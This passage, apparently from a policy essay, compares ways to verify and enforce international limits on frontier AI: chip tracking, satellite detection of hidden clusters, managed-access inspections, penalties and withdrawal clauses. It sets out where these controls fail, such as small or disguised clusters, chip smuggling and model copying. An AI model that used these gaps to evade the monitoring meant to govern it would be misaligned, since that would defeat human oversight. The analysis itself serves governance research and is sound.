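ICAO expects states to apply a new standard about eight months after the Council adopts it, and no majority of members has ever disapproved one. The ozone figure comes from the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), which records limits the parties adopted on 7 December 1995 and which took effect on 5 August 1996.

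If an aviation-style body adopted the new threshold today, the threshold would apply for about a month before the best models exceeded it. All four procedures would be too slow if the time were counted from the proposal instead of from adoption.

The three-month figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months, and it is based on models spanning less than a year. It also covers only the choice and interpretation of experiments, on tasks that give quick feedback. Nobody should expect a 460-fold rise. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computation and compared only the quality of final results, models' performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. At that rate the threshold would last more than three and a half years, and an aviation-style procedure would be fast enough. The choice of which ability to measure therefore matters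 as much as the choice of procedure.

Founders could avoid some of the delay by letting a technical body adjust the numbers. The European Commission can already change the European Union's compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. Cihon and colleagues suggest sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless members renew it. Members could also define the threshold relative to the best current models, so that it adjusts automatically, but then it would no longer correspond to a fixed level of danger.

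A body does more harm by tightening its rules late than by loosening them late. If it raises a threshold late, its testers waste time on harmless models. But a limit on computation must fall as training methods improve, and a body that lowers it late will miss dangerous models. A sensible procedure would apply tighter limits at once and give members time to overturn them.

### Who rules on a breach

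Independent judges can protect a small country from a large one, but large countries may refuse to accept them. A council of governments has more political weight, though its members tend to protect their allies. A committee that offers help encourages governments to admit their failures, but it has less influence over a government that breaks a rule deliberately.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) favours "transparent, impartial, and enforceable" ways of settling AI disputes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends that AI rules stop states from shielding themselves and their allies, as those with a Security Council veto can under nuclear control. Powerful states would have to agree to such rules first. The United States accepted such rules when it joined the World Trade Organization, but now keeps the appeals court there closed.

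Financial and technical help would have less effect on frontier developers than it had on Russia's CFC factories, which needed foreign money to close. It would be more useful to countries that want to supervise AI but have no experts to test it. Lawsuits are too slow for an emergency. For example, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization took more than three years to rule on Flight MH17 after receiving the case.

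An AI body could divide decisions between its technical staff and governments. Technical staff could decide whether a training run exceeded a numerical limit, and their finding could stand unless a large majority of governments voted against it. The chemical weapons treaty already uses this rule for challenge inspections. Deciding whether a model's abilities are too dangerous takes more judgement, and governments will want a vote on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests a narrower job for judges. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve searches for secret research.

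### What inspectors can count

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for checking compliance with an agreement on AI hardware. They divide the work into monitoring chips in declared data centres, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden stocks of existing chips.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from these factories to a registered data centre.

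Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for about a hundred clusters of 10,000.

Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on its size and on the training limit. Proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table assumes H100s running constantly at full speed, which is faster than they run in real training.

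| Chips | What an observer would see | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 317 years |

Satellites can detect most undisguised data centres of the size in the top row. One program that searched satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 of these chips need, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more. They also say that inspectors could not rule out a disguised site with as many as 100,000 chips.

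Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit of 10²⁷ against small hidden clusters, but probably not a limit of 10²⁴. This is a problem for the draft halt, which uses the lower limit. Governments could start with a high limit, but detection would become harder each time they lowered it.

### What inspectors cannot count

Research into better training methods needs little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft halt would register only clusters of more than sixteen. Larger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale.

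Inspectors would therefore have to rely mostly on people. Scher lists 28 methods for checking a ban on research, including interviews, stationing auditors inside companies and paying whistleblowers. An American programme that rewards people who report financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers can advance frontier AI, so inspectors could keep track of many of them. Tracking will become harder if AI systems do more of the research, since they are easy to copy and hard to find.

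The accounting that nuclear inspectors use also can't detect the copying of a model. Stolen plutonium may show up as a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing.

Gomes opposes simply restricting published models, because people would turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unsupervised copies. He would let models circulate and build controls into the chips that run them. This could work in new data centres, but it would take years to reach older hardware, and people can already run smaller models on ordinary computers.

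### Checking a data centre without taking its secrets

Managed access, borrowed from the chemical weapons treaty, could let an AI inspector learn whether a developer kept a rule without seeing its code.

Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which an operator would declare what its chips have been doing, and inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on a small computer that both sides trust. Meters on the data centre's power supply would show roughly how much computing took place. If the meters indicated ten units of work and the declared tasks accounted for seven, the operator would have to explain the other three. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors combine this method with records kept by the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

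Methods that rely on people could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Physical security at data centre entrances is simpler. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that within two years rival states could jointly watch these entrances to check that nobody removes chips.

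The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how inspectors could test the model itself using confidential computing, a feature of recent chips. The developer supplies the model, the inspector supplies the test, and each learns only the result. The Board warns that some states could probably break this protection. It also suggests neutral data centres that rival governments would build and guard together. Experts disagree widely on whether rival states could rely on checks built into the hardware. Optimists expect such checks to be in production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think this is impossible.

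The chemical inspectors' experience suggests that a test for agreed abilities could miss a dangerous one that nobody had thought of, as their instruments can miss an unlisted poison. Secrecy also matters more in AI, because an inspector who copied a model would have the finished product, whereas a chemical sample might reveal part of a recipe. The draft halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Where access is limited, inspectors have to trust the devices that run the checks, and each government will suspect that a rival has tampered with them.

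### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW until 2018, argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü 2026, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). People cite nuclear inspection most often as a precedent, but many specialists think it is a poor one.

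Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the objections to the comparison. AI is software with uses across the economy, while a nuclear weapon is a physical object with one purpose. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes faster than institutions do, and governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that inspectors have no equivalent of nuclear material to measure when they assess what an AI system can do. Without such a measure, an "IAEA for AI" would have the same structure as the IAEA but lack the knowledge that makes the IAEA's findings credible.

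Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear history gives scholars a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, shows which plans failed and why, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker one to copy the IAEA, and Hatz reports that many scholars reject copying any single institution.

The comparison with nuclear inspection works better for chips. In an earlier study that Hatz discusses, Mauricio Baker argues that if inspectors concentrate on hardware and prepare their methods in advance, checking an AI agreement need be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. Chips can be counted and few companies make them, but they do not give off radiation that would help inspectors find them. Even with perfect records of chips, an AI body would depend on governments to let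 its inspectors in, as the IAEA does in Iran.

Hatz's review also gives a political explanation for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once both superpowers could destroy each other and each wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have not yet reached a similar understanding about AI.

### Penalties and exit

Trade exclusion has a better record than the other penalties in the eight cases, and chips are the obvious thing to withhold in AI. American export controls on China give some idea of how well this works. Gomes points out that in January 2025, despite severe restrictions on its hardware, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it claimed rivalled leading systems. US prosecutors have also broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about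 5,000 chips, few enough to hide from a satellite. Exclusion makes a large project more expensive but does not reliably stop a small one.

It also works mainly against countries that buy chips. The United States designs most of the leading chips, and no group of members could easily cut off its supply. Referral to the UN Security Council would likewise be of little use against the United States or China, because both can veto the Council's decisions.

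Founders also have to decide how easily members can leave. An easy exit makes governments more willing to join, but a member could leave just as a limit began to matter. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea used that clause. With the same notice period, the other members of an AI body would have little time to respond, since 10,000 H100s at full speed could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, 78 times the limit in the draft halt.

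A longer notice period would help only if the departing government respected it. Members could get stronger protection by selling chips on condition that monitoring continues after the buyer leaves the body, much as the IAEA has the right to take back material it has supplied. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined go further, using chips that stop working unless somebody renews their licence. Baker and colleagues urge caution with devices that can be used to punish as well as monitor, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any punishment. China would be very unlikely to accept chips that the United States alone could switch off.

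### One body or several

A single organisation could handle standards, inspections and penalties together. Cihon and colleagues see advantages in this. Poor countries could send experts to one set of meetings instead of ten, and the rules would be less likely to conflict. Such a conflict arose when the ozone treaty encouraged factories for years to switch to HFCs, which are greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

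A central body is also slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Companies can lobby one institution more cheaply than several, and a central body that fails may discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues prefer a well-designed central body to several separate ones, but they think a badly designed one could be worse than none, because it would block better efforts.

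A 2020 prediction that AI governance would stay fragmented for some time has proved correct. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) treats the organisation that China proposed as one of many overlapping institutions. Some of this division is useful, because the tasks need different members. A scientific panel benefits from including every country, while a system for tracking chips could start with the few countries that make them and the two that use most of them.

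Competing bodies weaken certification more than any other task. The Financial Action Task Force can pressure a country because banks everywhere consult the same lists. If the United States and China each backed their own auditors, a country that failed one inspection could apply to the other side's auditors, and importers would have to decide which certificate to believe.
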